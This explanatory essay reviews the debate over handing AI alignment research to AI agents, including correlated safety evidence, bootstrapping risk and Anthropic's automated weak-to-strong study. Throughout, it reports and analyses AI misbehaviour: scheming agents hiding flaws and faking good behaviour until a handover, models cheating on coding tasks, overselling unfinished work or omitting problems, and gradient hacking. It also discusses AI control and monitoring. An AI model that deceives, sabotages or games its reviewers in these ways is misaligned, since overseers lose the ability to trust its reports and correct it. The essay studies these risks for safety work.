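Commenters immediately objected that this argument would wrongly rule out most office jobs too, since they consist of thinking that somebody has outsourced. Tim Cook couldn't design an iPhone, and the head of Boeing couldn't design an aeroplane, yet their companies make these products.

Wentworth answered that successful outsourcing usually has one of three explanations. The client could have done the work herself, as when a former programmer manages programmers; the product is fairly standard, like a simple will, so other experts notice bad work even if clients don't; or the real aim is only to keep up appearances. When none of these applies, he expects mediocre results more often than total failure. He gives the example of his uncle in the septic business, who hired someone to write a customer-tracking app that is a mess.

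One commenter pointed out that you don't need to know how to code to notice that an app is slow and buggy. Another listed projects that were hard to carry out but easy to judge. Anyone could see that the Apollo 11 astronauts had landed on the Moon and come back, so judging whether President Kennedy's goal had been met didn't require understanding rockets. By contrast, Louis XV could offer plenty of money and status for a smallpox vaccine, but nobody in his time had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked.

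By the end of this exchange, the two sides mostly agreed that a layperson can buy anything she can test, and that nobody has a good test for alignment yet. Wentworth's general claim about outsourcing is therefore too broad, but his claim about alignment still holds.

A later review of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* suggested training the AI to explain its answers in whatever way is most useful to its audience. The reviewer noted that people who know little about alignment could confirm that the explanations were good on other subjects, but could not confirm that they were still good on alignment. The reviewer thought a very cautious developer might still benefit from the approach by taking one step at a time and reflecting at length on the AI's proposals, but that a reckless one would ask its AI about alignment and follow whatever overconfident plan it gave.

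### Garbage in, garbage out

In February 2025, Yudkowsky raised this problem with Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher who had written an essay on how to hand safety work over to AI. Yudkowsky asked for a simple explanation of how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could end up with an AI that they justifiably trust to report good ones. Programmers call the problem "garbage in, garbage out," meaning that even a program that works well gives bad results if it receives bad data.

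Yudkowsky's example was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. He imagined that in 2020 it wanted to train an AI to say honestly whether the foundation's forecast of AGI in 2050 came from groundless thinking and social conformity. In this scenario, the foundation can train the AI only on material the foundation itself produced. Whenever it runs an essay contest to find its mistakes, its judges give the prize to someone who says AI is even less of a risk than the foundation thinks. An AI trained on their decisions would learn to write reassuring essays. Yudkowsky added that his own institute would have the same trouble, because the training would find the flaws in its judges too.

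Other commenters thought this was unfair to the foundation, whose 2020 report gave a wide range of dates for AGI and about a 15% chance that it would arrive before 2036. They may be right, but the argument applies to any organisation with a blind spot.

Clymer first answered with a scheme in which developers would train an AI to simulate Yudkowsky doing three months of work. Copies of it would then build and check a simulation of him doing six months of work, those would build one for twelve months, and so on up to many decades. At each step the AI would go only slightly beyond what its predecessor could check. Wentworth objected that some thinking has to happen in sequence, so a group of people with three months each can't generally do what one person does in six. Clymer agreed that the scheme was probably far from the best one and said he had described it in detail to find out where they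 disagreed.

Clymer (2025) gives a fuller reply in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, which proposes that developers grade how an AI reaches its opinions instead of the opinions themselves. They would give it research questions and score how it responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. Clymer compares the graders to the sweepers in curling, who keep the stone moving in the right direction but don't place it on the target. Developers would train several such agents under slightly different conditions and consult them all on questions like whether to deploy a model.

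Graders can do this only for questions simple enough for them to follow, so the AI's skill and honesty have to carry over to harder ones. Clymer argues that skill will eventually carry over, because an AI that can't manage complex tasks isn't yet catastrophically dangerous. This argument doesn't apply to honesty. An agent might learn more about the minimum wage than any economist and still tell politicians what they want to hear, which would fit its training perfectly if that training rewarded reasoning that looked reasonable to people. Clymer finds it plausible that AI will behave like this by default. He claims only that developers will be no worse off than if people had done the research, provided the agents mostly do their jobs in earnest, as human employees do, and keep doing so as the work gets harder.

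To reduce bias among graders, he suggests training on questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, rather than whether to outlaw guns. He admits that this won't remove all bias, but says the agents only have to reach better conclusions than people would. As a baseline, developers could train agents to imitate the most reasonable people from every political camp and let them research and debate for a long time.

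This is a better answer to political bias than to Yudkowsky's example. People know they disagree about guns, so they can avoid the subject or recruit graders from both sides. The foundation's judges, though, all make the same mistake without knowing it.

Clymer's suggestions for testing the method are more promising. One, which Carlsmith also made, is to keep recent data out of the training and score the agents' forecasts. Yudkowsky's imaginary foundation could have trained an AI on text from before 2015 and scored its forecasts of AI progress over the next five years. The scores would then have depended on what happened rather than on the judges' opinions. Clymer also suggests checking how much of the alignment research of 2020 to 2025 the agents can rediscover. This test is weaker because developers would have to score it by the field's current opinion of that research, which skeptics don't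 trust.

A commenter thought Clymer was using "slop" to mean bad work, not bad work that looks good. In the commenter's experience, finding and fixing a language model's mistakes in mathematics seemed to take longer than doing the work from scratch. Clymer replied that his agents would also learn to look for subtle mistakes, to the extent that people identify them in training. Skeptics doubt that people will identify enough of them.

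Another participant in the discussion distinguished between using AI to speed up research and deferring to its conclusions. He thought AI systems that could do a week of machine learning work, but had no interesting ideas, might make safety research five to ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, a speedup that large would require such tasks to make up at least 80 to 90% of the research. A critic replied that they don't, because solving alignment requires a person to understand deeply what intelligence and agency are. "Garbage in, garbage out" is a good argument against deferring to an AI, but a much weaker one against having it run experiments that a person designed and will interpret.

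### How errors arise without scheming

Clymer says the main weakness of his proposal is that the agents might be scheming, and would seem to seek the truth only as long as it served them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even without scheming. Their paper is about developers who wrongly believe they have found a way to align the next system. It leaves out cases where people and AI together can't find one, because then the developers would at least know they had failed.

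Suppose graders consistently overrate some kind of experiment, such as honesty tests that a model can easily recognise as tests. If developers train an AI on these grades, it will learn to produce more such experiments, and reviewers who think like the graders will approve them. This can happen even if the AI has no hidden objective and nobody is careless.

Developers can't avoid the problem by handing over only crisp tasks, because those also involve many small judgements. An AI that looks for misbehaviour in another model has to decide what to look for, how to set up the test, how to interpret what the model did and what to report. Anthropic already delegates many decisions like these. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that by the end of 2025 Claude was doing most of the transcript reading, running automated audits for misalignment and writing almost all of the research code. Bowkis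 and colleagues expect agents to later invent the measures as well.

In a response to Leike's post, one critic argued that these small judgements are too numerous to check, so mistakes could enter almost anywhere. Someone, apparently Leike, replied that most of the judgements arguably don't matter much. He expected a period in which people would still evaluate the important results and could tell the AI to avoid errors it kept repeating. He also agreed that fuzzy tasks are one of the plan's biggest weak points and had seen little progress. He is probably right that most of the small decisions are harmless, but the harmful ones may look just as trivial.

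As evidence, Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, reports that oversell unfinished work, and cheating on coding tasks, which appears to get worse as tasks get harder. These examples show that current AI makes this kind of mistake, but people caught all of them, so they give little idea of how many others go unnoticed.

### Five reasons AI errors may be harder to spot

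Human research also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI research to be worse. Some of these reasons apply almost equally to human research.

One reason is optimisation pressure. When developers train an AI on human approval, it loses reward for the mistakes that reviewers notice, so training tends to remove those and leave the ones they miss. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, and some build careers on results that later turn out to be wrong. But a person gets at most a few hundred reviews in a lifetime, while a model in training can get far more.

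AI may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Models can also tell who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so an AI could give a test away in ways that no reviewer would check. But this difference between people and AI could also help reviewers. People often overlook mistakes that they would have made themselves, and an odd mistake sometimes stands out. If people and AI make different mistakes, they may catch more by checking each other's work than by checking their own.

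AI systems doing alignment research would also be more alike than human researchers. Copies of one model share weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training data and a training process, so they will probably make many of the same mistakes and miss them in each other's work. Human researchers share assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without supporting evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Still, unlike copies of a model, physicists in different countries had different teachers and rivals. Using models from several companies would help somewhat, although those models learn from much of the same text.

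AI can also produce far more research than people can. A larger body of evidence can contain more hidden connections, and reviewers with a lot to read are more likely to approve work without checking it carefully. Human science already has this problem on a smaller scale.

Finally, a method for aligning superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because they use concepts with no human equivalent. At least a few people can check even very specialised human proofs. This problem doesn't yet apply to an AI at the level of the best human experts, which is all the plan requires at first.

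Two of the five reasons, strange mistakes and incomprehensible arguments, are mostly specific to AI. Human science already suffers from the other three, and nobody knows how much worse AI would make them. Bowkis and colleagues write only that AI research could contain more errors than equivalent human research after human review. Their main worry doesn't depend on AI research being worse. If human alignment research is equally unreliable, developers have a second reason to distrust their safety assessments.

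### When ten good studies give a bad answer

Developers can also combine sound studies wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. The combined evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but they might all rely on the same theory of AI behaviour. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

The paper gives no numbers for this, but an example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that an AI passes each study with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.3 if it is scheming. Each pass then triples the odds that the AI is safe. If a developer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely and then sees ten independent passes, the odds of safety become 3^10, or 59,049 to 1, which leaves about a 0.002% chance that the AI is scheming.

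Now suppose that all ten studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming AI passes each study with probability 0.9, just as a safe one does. The probability that a scheming AI passes all ten is therefore

0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.000005 + 0.034868 ≈ 0.0349.

A safe AI passes all ten studies with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.3487. If the AI passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming is 0.0349 / (0.0349 + 0.3487), or about 9%. A developer who treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 5,000.

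| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |

After the first few studies, more of the same kind barely reduce the risk. Even a million passes would leave it at about 9%, because none of the studies tests the assumption. If ten studies were instead split into two groups of five that rest on different assumptions, each with its own 10% chance of being false, ten passes would leave a risk of about 1%. Automation makes it easy to run more studies, but they won't necessarily rest on different assumptions.

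This example makes the problem look easier than it is, because the developer can do the calculation only if she knows about the shared assumption and how likely it is to be false. Bowkis and colleagues trace such connections between papers to the AI agents, to the biases of human reviewers and to the methods and concepts that researchers have in common. Some are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal workings. Others may be visible only when someone considers a whole group of papers together, even though no two seem connected. Connections can also appear suddenly. If the next AI learns gradient hacking (manipulating its own training so that its goals survive), every paper that assumed it couldn't might fail at once.

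*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* contains a mild real example. Its AI agents worked on ten alignment failures, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. If such training undoes one improvement, it may well undo the others.

A developer could simplify the calculation by having an AI pick out a few key papers, but she would then depend on its judgement about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on one another. Engineers have proposed them for safety assessments in other fields. They are good for tracking known connections, but they don't reveal ones nobody has thought of.

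### Why later corrections may come too late

Science has progressed despite a lot of bad judgement. Physicists, for example, gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity. Bowkis and colleagues attribute much of scientific progress to this kind of correction, which works well where hypotheses are easy to test and less well in fields like psychology.

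One of the main reasons for optimism is that people have a good record of evaluating normal science, which leads Carlsmith to expect them to be fairly good at evaluating experimental alignment research. If that record depends mostly on corrections made years later, it is good evidence that a field will eventually get things right, but it is less reassuring for a company that must decide this month whether to deploy an AI.

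Researchers also lack a safe way to find out that their alignment research was wrong. An overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A harmless test is safe but gives only indirect evidence of how an AI would behave with real power, and giving it that power to find out may be disastrous. Capabilities researchers rarely face this trade-off.

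How much this matters depends partly on how abruptly things go wrong. Leike expects automated alignment researchers to develop through many small improvements to existing models, which would let developers improve their safeguards along the way. Gradual development helps if misalignment first shows up as minor misbehaviour, but not much if it stays hidden until the AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, the case that worries skeptics most.

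### Two possible remedies

More human feedback won't solve the problem, because people's approval is a poor guide on these tasks. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives. One, like Clymer's proposal, is to train AI on easier tasks and rely on it to generalise to harder ones. For example, developers might want an AI that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since anyone can check those predictions. The tasks seem similar, and an AI that is good at one may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do.

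But the AI learns only how models behave on the existing tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, it may become expert in something other than honesty. Developers also can't confirm that its skill has carried over, because they would have to judge the experiments it designs. They would need a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result, and nobody has one.

Some people hope that training on a wider range of checkable tasks will be enough, and point out that models already write well even though good writing is hard to define. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good judges of writing, so human feedback works there. That success is weak evidence about how models will do on tasks that people judge badly.

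The other remedy is scalable oversight, in which debate or a similar method could break a safety assessment into smaller questions that people can answer. Some of these questions will still require judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next AI. That is tolerable as long as each question is easier to judge than the whole assessment, but whether this is true of alignment research is an open question.

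Combining the pieces is harder. Debate works best when a conclusion follows logically from its parts, so that a person can reject it by finding one bad step. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain pieces of evidence that overlap in complicated ways. In the example of the ten studies, ten perfect debates could show that each study was sound within its limits, and the developer could still estimate the risk at 0.002% instead of 9%.

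Bowkis and colleagues suggest several projects that might help. In one, an AI would condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. A second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, and the first would be scored on how often the second succeeded. This would reduce the reading, but because the score rewards agreement with the original conclusions, a false assumption behind all of them could easily survive. Another project would have one AI hide errors in a collection of papers and see which ones people find with the help of other AI systems. This addresses the problem more directly, since the experimenters know where the errors are.

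### Replies to the institute's paper

Most of the published replies are comments on a summary of the paper on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of this debate takes place. One reader thought the paper's target was too narrow. He hoped AI would build a complete theory of alignment from the ground up, doing centuries of human work in years, instead of writing a safety assessment for each new model. A theory like that might well include proofs, which are easier to check. But someone would still have to judge whether the theory describes the AI that a company has built, which is a fuzzy task.

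An engineer who works on verifying physical AI systems argued that the hard part is smaller than the paper suggests. Testers in his field can measure whether they have tried enough situations, and they have methods for discovering kinds of situations they missed. He believed that many concrete failures, once found, could become ordinary checks. He conceded that this doesn't solve how to combine overlapping evidence or show whether a test is relevant to alignment. He thought the truly difficult cases were systems that behave differently because somebody is measuring them.

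The most important objection was that the paper puts too much emphasis on overconfidence. The commenter argued that people who know AI research contains slop will trust it less, and might give millions of AI papers only as much weight as thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort, because developers would get much less out of automation than they had hoped.

A fixed discount is reasonable for mistakes scattered at random through the research, but it doesn't work well for shared ones. Suppose the developer in the earlier example counts every study at half its weight. Ten passes then count as five, and she puts the risk of scheming at 0.4%, which is still more than 20 times too low. To get the right answer, she would have to count the ten studies as about two. If the AI produced a thousand studies with the same assumption, she would have to count those as about two as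 well, so no fixed discount can be right for both.

Another commenter compared this with the way banks priced packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated how likely the loans were to fail together using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model was sensible on its own terms, but the combined result was catastrophically wrong when prices fell. The commenter doubted that better methods of combining the evidence would have caught the mistake, since nobody involved had a reason to question where the evidence came from. He also cited aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s that flew into the ground while the autopilot worked exactly as specified. Engineers had checked the automation thoroughly against the specification, but only outside researchers who studied how pilots behave could explain how the crews had become confused about what the autopilot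 was doing.

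## Arguments that an AI must be aligned before it can help with alignment

Even a well-meaning AI could make all the errors described so far. Some skeptics doubt that developers will have a well-meaning AI clever enough to be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares make this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which they argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's will cause human extinction.

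Clymer quotes the central passage, from page 190, in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, his reply to the book. Yudkowsky and Soares write there that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve alignment any more than people can, and that "You'd need an AI smart enough to exceed humanity's geniuses." They add that nobody should build such an AI, or could trust it, before solving alignment. As a list of steps, the argument is roughly this:

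1. Only an AI more capable than the best human researchers could solve alignment.
2. Nobody can trust an AI that capable until somebody has solved alignment.
3. A merely human-level AI might be trustworthy, but it couldn't solve alignment.
4. So developers can't get a solution from an AI they can trust unless they already have one.

The authors claim only that a human-level AI would admit it couldn't do the job "if it was being honest with you", not that it would be trustworthy.

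The conclusion follows if "solving alignment" means the same thing throughout the argument, but it could mean either aligning a superintelligence or aligning the next AI, which is a little more capable than the current one. Aligning a superintelligence may well take a genius, but that doesn't mean developers must know how to do it before they can trust an AI that is slightly better at research than they are. If developers can align the next AI first and build on that, the circularity goes away, and most of the replies try to show that they can.

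### Does the work need a genius?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim about geniuses in the book's online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They say people who tackle alignment directly usually end up trying to understand much more about what intelligence is and how to build it. They add that scientists have made little progress on that in seventy years, and they think any AI that could finish the job would be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive". A critical review, *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, disputes that progress has been this slow and objects that Yudkowsky and Soares still think within MIRI's paradigm. Someone outside that paradigm may not believe that alignment requires a deep theory of intelligence.

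Leike responds in *Alignment is not solved* that if people can work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher can too. A skeptic could agree and add that people might need a century. They would then disagree about how much ordinary research labour AI can supply, and how far that labour can replace brilliance.

AI could do a lot of alignment research. Clymer imagines running 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed. Together they would do 100,000 years of work in a year, or about 8,300 in a month. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, around 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and around 600 did by 2025. A field of 600 people would need about 14 years to match one month of work by Clymer's copies.

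That sum holds only if the copies can usefully work in parallel, so Wentworth's objection about thinking that has to happen in sequence applies here too. A chain of thought that would take one person ten years would still take a year. Clymer admits this could be a big problem. He suggests that the AI systems might help arrange a short national or international pause, and a one-year pause would be enough in this example.

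Leike also expects quantity to make up for some lack of research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Models could try many ideas that a person with better taste would skip, people could filter the findings, and the models could replicate the most interesting ones several times. This seems reasonable for experiments, where a surprising result often stands out. It is less promising for the kind of theory that Yudkowsky and Soares think is missing, because replication can't show that a theory is about the right thing.

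Human-level AI may also not last long enough to be much use. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI argues that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats this as partly up to developers. In *How do we more safely defer to AIs* (2026), he advises handing safety work to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. A company that follows this advice has to forgo stronger systems, possibly while its competitors use them.

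Nobody has shown that alignment needs more than human genius, and the slow progress of a small field is weak evidence that it does. In the book's defence, nobody has shown that ordinary labour is enough either.

### Does the helper need to be fully aligned?

The claim that nobody could trust a highly capable AI rests on how developers train these systems. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. *IABIED Book Review* illustrates this with a 2022 experiment in the video game CoinRun. Researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that they always placed at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. In training, the AI would have scored the same whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the end, and it had learned the wrong goal. An AI trained to do honest research might similarly learn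 to do research that looks honest to whoever grades it.

Clymer thinks training often generalises better than this. Researchers have trained models to follow instructions on a narrow set of tasks, such as answering questions in English, and found that the models also followed instructions about programming or in other languages. He makes a similar point about evolution, which skeptics often use as an example of goals that differ from what was selected for. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and people invented contraception, but most still want children.

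Leike has more direct evidence from automated auditing, which his team at Anthropic uses to test its models. One AI invents awkward scenarios and tries to provoke the model into misbehaving, and another judges the result. He reported that the company's models improved a lot on this test during 2025, and that simple additions to the training data cut one kind of misbehaviour to essentially zero. He also calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

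None of this shows how an AI would behave if it could actually take over, and developers can't safely give it the chance to find out. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith considers this the most central challenge.

Clymer thinks it at least plausible that today's ordinary training methods could produce an AI that stays safe even with unlimited power, but he would rather not rely on this. He calls this standard the "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in charge even when it could rule the world. He thinks most people would fail, including a seemingly kind college friend who said he would kill everyone and replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

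But Clymer's main claim is that developers need only an AI that reliably follows instructions on machine learning projects that would take a human expert about a year. They can train it on such projects and then use it on similar ones. To seize power, it would have to disobey instructions during a task much like those it was trained on, a situation far closer to its training than being given control of an army. He accepts that it might still disobey if AI systems learn to scheme by default, but he thinks it is uncertain whether they will.

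One commenter replied that a question can seem open only because you haven't seen the argument that settles it. His example was the last digit of 139!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139, which must be 0 because one of those numbers is 10. He thought Yudkowsky had found reasoning about AI that is about as hard to ignore once you've seen it. This is a good warning against treating ignorance as a 50% probability. But anyone can check the argument about 139! in a few seconds, while well-informed people have studied the arguments about scheming for years and still disagree.

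A more substantial objection is that a year of useful research requires general problem-solving ability. An agent with that ability could also ask itself why it is doing the project and what it would do with more power, and its answers might lead it to behave very differently than it did in training. Some skeptics even consider partial alignment worthless. In their view, any AI that doesn't truly share human values would get more of what it wants by taking over, so only its ability to do so matters.

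The claim that an AI must be aligned before it can help with alignment seems too strong for an assistant with limited opportunities to misbehave. Many employees don't share their employer's values, and most of them still do their jobs, partly because they have other motives and partly because they would get caught if they didn't. The claim is a better argument against giving an AI authority that nobody can take back.

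### Three meanings of "aligned enough"

Much of this disagreement comes from using "aligned" for several different requirements. Greenblatt lists what he thinks developers would need from AI systems that do virtually all the work of aligning their successors. The systems must not be scheming, must be aligned (in the sense of trying their best) and effective even on messy work that is hard to check, and must be wise, which includes reasoning well about subjects where feedback is poor or absent.

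Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to review the honesty tests its successor just passed, and the tests have a flaw that would let a dishonest model pass.

- An agent that engages in sabotage notices the flaw and hides it, because it wants the successor deployed.
- An agent that doesn't try its best suspects a flaw but leaves it out, because training has taught it that reports without problems get better marks.
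- An agent with poor judgement never sees the flaw and sincerely reports that the tests are fine.

The developer gets the same reassuring report from all three, but she would need different methods to prevent each one.

Sabotage is the hardest to test for, since a scheming AI can behave well whenever it expects somebody to check. Developers can partly compensate with AI control, which means restricting and monitoring an AI so that it can't do much damage even if it is hostile. Greenblatt expects control to become infeasible once AI is capable enough.

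Lack of effort is easier to study, because researchers can plant flaws and see whether the agent reports them. Greenblatt told Transformer that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, discourages them from pointing out problems in their own work. Users of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in late 2025, found that it sometimes failed to mention an obvious problem but identified it immediately when they asked. Asking directly is an easy remedy when the model can identify the problem.

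It does not help when a model is sincerely wrong. Transformer also cites a study in which language models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they were. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, did not think this was necessarily deception: "That's what it actually thinks for that moment." Good judgement is also hard to train because developers who lack it will reward the wrong answers, a problem Yudkowsky described as "garbage in, garbage out".

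The book's circularity argument is mainly about sabotage. Alignment usually refers to an AI's motives, not its knowledge, so even a perfectly aligned AI could approve a dangerous successor by mistake. Solving alignment first, even if that were possible, would not make the AI's advice reliable.

A helper's job determines how many of these requirements it must meet. An agent that runs an experiment designed by a person can save a lot of time even if it is lazy or has poor judgement, provided that somebody checks the results and limits what it can do. An agent that decides whether to deploy its successor must meet all three requirements. The claim that an AI must be aligned before it can help is therefore false for much of the routine work, but close to true for the decisions that the plan eventually hands over to AI.

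### Bootstrapping from one AI to the next

The plan's supporters hope to reach those decisions gradually. In a 2023 interview quoted in *Lessons from Jan Leike*, Leike said that aligning the next generation of AI, which he called GPT-N+1, was "a substantially easier problem" than aligning superintelligence. Under this approach, known as bootstrapping, no generation has to align superintelligence in one step if each can align the next.

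*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives an example of how it could work:

1. People train an agent on research projects that would take a human expert 12 months, while they can still reliably check that it follows instructions.
2. They ask this agent to build a system that they can trust with 24-month projects.
3. They ask the 24-month system to build one that they can trust outside machine learning, in fields such as leadership and diplomacy.
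4. The process continues, and an agent at the end of it might pass the god emperor test even though the first one would have failed.

This works only if building a trustworthy 24-month agent is a project of 12 months or less, and if the weaker agent can supervise the stronger one. Clymer suggests having many 12-month agents together grade a single 24-month agent. Another option is to give the weaker agents answers that the stronger one doesn't have, such as how past events turned out, so that they can grade forecasts they could not have made themselves. This would be a sound test of forecasting but a weaker test of honesty, since an agent could choose to forecast accurately only when it knows that somebody has the answers.

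A commenter asked how anybody would oversee an AI doing alignment research that people can't evaluate. Clymer answered with the example of superintelligences building Dyson spheres, huge structures that would collect a star's energy. A slightly weaker superintelligence would oversee that work instead of people, and an AI slightly weaker than that one would have overseen it in turn. The chain leads back to an AI that people did align, which needn't have been much smarter than they are. He argues that no step involves a big jump, because more capable AI systems also put more work into checking.

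The commenter thought this treated alignment as one thing that each AI can pass on whole. He suspected that alignment is more like the experience needed to handle ten thousand special cases. A method that stops a model from inventing facts may do little to stop it from flattering people, and an AI that can be trusted to follow accounting rules may be no use in supervising a Dyson sphere. He compared alignment to computer security, where engineers have fixed holes for decades without getting close to software that has none, because new features keep creating more.

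AI systems may also pass on their faults to the models they train. Transformer compares this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as it is passed along. After a few generations, "check your work carefully" could turn into "make your work look carefully checked". In an early example of one model training another, Claude Sonnet 5 trained a checkpoint (a saved version) of Claude Opus 4.8, but a single step can't show whether faults build up over ten generations.

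Clymer set out conditions for starting such a chain in an earlier essay, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. He considers the handover complete once AI agents do most of a company's AI research and human oversight has little effect on safety, whatever the official procedures are. If agents finish 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, for example, a person's approval of them is a formality.

He thinks handing over improves safety if the agents are more capable than the staff they replace in every way that matters for the task, and also more trustworthy. Months of working with the agents could establish that they are capable. He expects trust to be harder to verify, and proposes four kinds of argument for it:

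- The agents are roughly aligned and will work to stay that way, for instance by questioning each other and looking for signs of drift.
- The agents watch each other so closely that hostile ones can't safely coordinate.
- AI systems have already done so much research under human supervision on whether to hand over that more of it would hardly change the answer.
- Rewards give the agents about as much reason to behave well as human employees have.

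Clymer argues that an agent's behaviour is unlikely to change wildly on the day of the handover unless the agent was faking before. This is plausible for laziness and bad judgement, which should show up in earlier work. But the argument doesn't cover the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most, in which the agent was faking.

### How small risks add up over ten steps

One commenter on Clymer's reply supposed that alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, and noted that the chance of the whole chain working is then easy to calculate. If an AI at each step has the same independent chance *p* of passing on a serious failure that nobody catches, the chance of at least one such failure in ten steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. For *p* = 0.02, this is about 18%.

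| Chance of a missed failure at each step | Chance of at least one in ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 18% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |

Keeping the total risk below 1% requires no more than about 0.1% per step. Developers couldn't confirm a figure that low from their record alone. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, they would need about 3,000 consecutive steps without a failure to be 95% confident of it, but they will have only a few generations of AI to learn from.

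These figures are illustrations, and the real risk could be much lower or higher. It would be lower if people or later AI systems often found missed failures in time to undo them. If they undid half, the effective risk per step would fall from 2% to 1%, and the total risk would fall from 18% to just under 10%. Recovery is much more likely after an honest mistake than after sabotage, because a scheming AI would try to hide the sabotage and could build successors that help it.

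The total risk also depends on whether the risk at each step rises or falls. If each generation invents better ways to check the next, the risk might start at 2% and halve at every step, for a total of about 4%. If alignment instead gets harder as AI becomes more capable, and the risk rises by one percentage point at every step, the total is about 49%. Clymer's argument that checking keeps pace with capability supports a roughly constant or falling risk, while the comparison with computer security supports a rising one. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) offers some support to both sides, reporting the impression that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

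Taking smaller steps lowers the total risk only if the risk per step falls faster than the number of steps rises. Splitting ten steps into twenty and halving the risk of each from 2% to 1% leaves the total at 18%. If the risk of each falls to 0.5%, the total drops to about 10%. The case for small steps is therefore strongest if most failures come from an AI having to judge something very different from itself.

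The calculation also assumes that the steps fail independently. If all ten steps use the same alignment method, with a 2% chance that it fails at every step and a 98% chance that it works at every step, the total risk is only 2%. But AI systems that share a method probably share blind spots, which makes a failure at any step harder to catch. Clymer suggests using a varied population of AI researchers that are likely to go wrong in different ways and can correct each other's faults. He also hopes that developers could detect an AI's plan to behave well only until it is assigned to build its successor.

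Developers can also stop early. Three steps with a 2% risk each carry a total risk of about 6%, and three steps might be enough if the resulting AI can help governments agree on a pause or find a more reliable method. Whether even 6% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Clymer's test is whether handing over is safer than leaving people in charge of the same work. People supervising an AI they no longer understand could easily do worse. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject both options because they think nobody should build the AI.

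## Experiments in which AI agents worked on alignment problems with a score

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which AI agents worked on alignment problems for days with little human direction. In both, the researchers chose problems that a computer could score. This let them measure progress without relying on human judgment, which skeptics distrust, but it also excluded most of the research that skeptics worry about.

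### Weak-to-strong supervision and its score

The first study was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for the people supervising a stronger one. For example, the task might be to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The weak model, called the teacher, labels thousands of pairs and gets many wrong. Researchers then train the strong model, called the student, on those labels. The student can still outperform its teacher, because it may already be able to recognize good replies and need only a rough indication of what people want from it.

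To find out how good the student could have been, researchers train another copy of the strong model on the correct labels. Its score is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 64.6% of the time has a PGR of 4.6/20, or 0.23, and one that is right 79.4% of the time has a PGR of 19.4/20, or 0.97. A student as accurate as its teacher scores 0, and a less accurate one gets a negative score.

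In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents worked for five days, about 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

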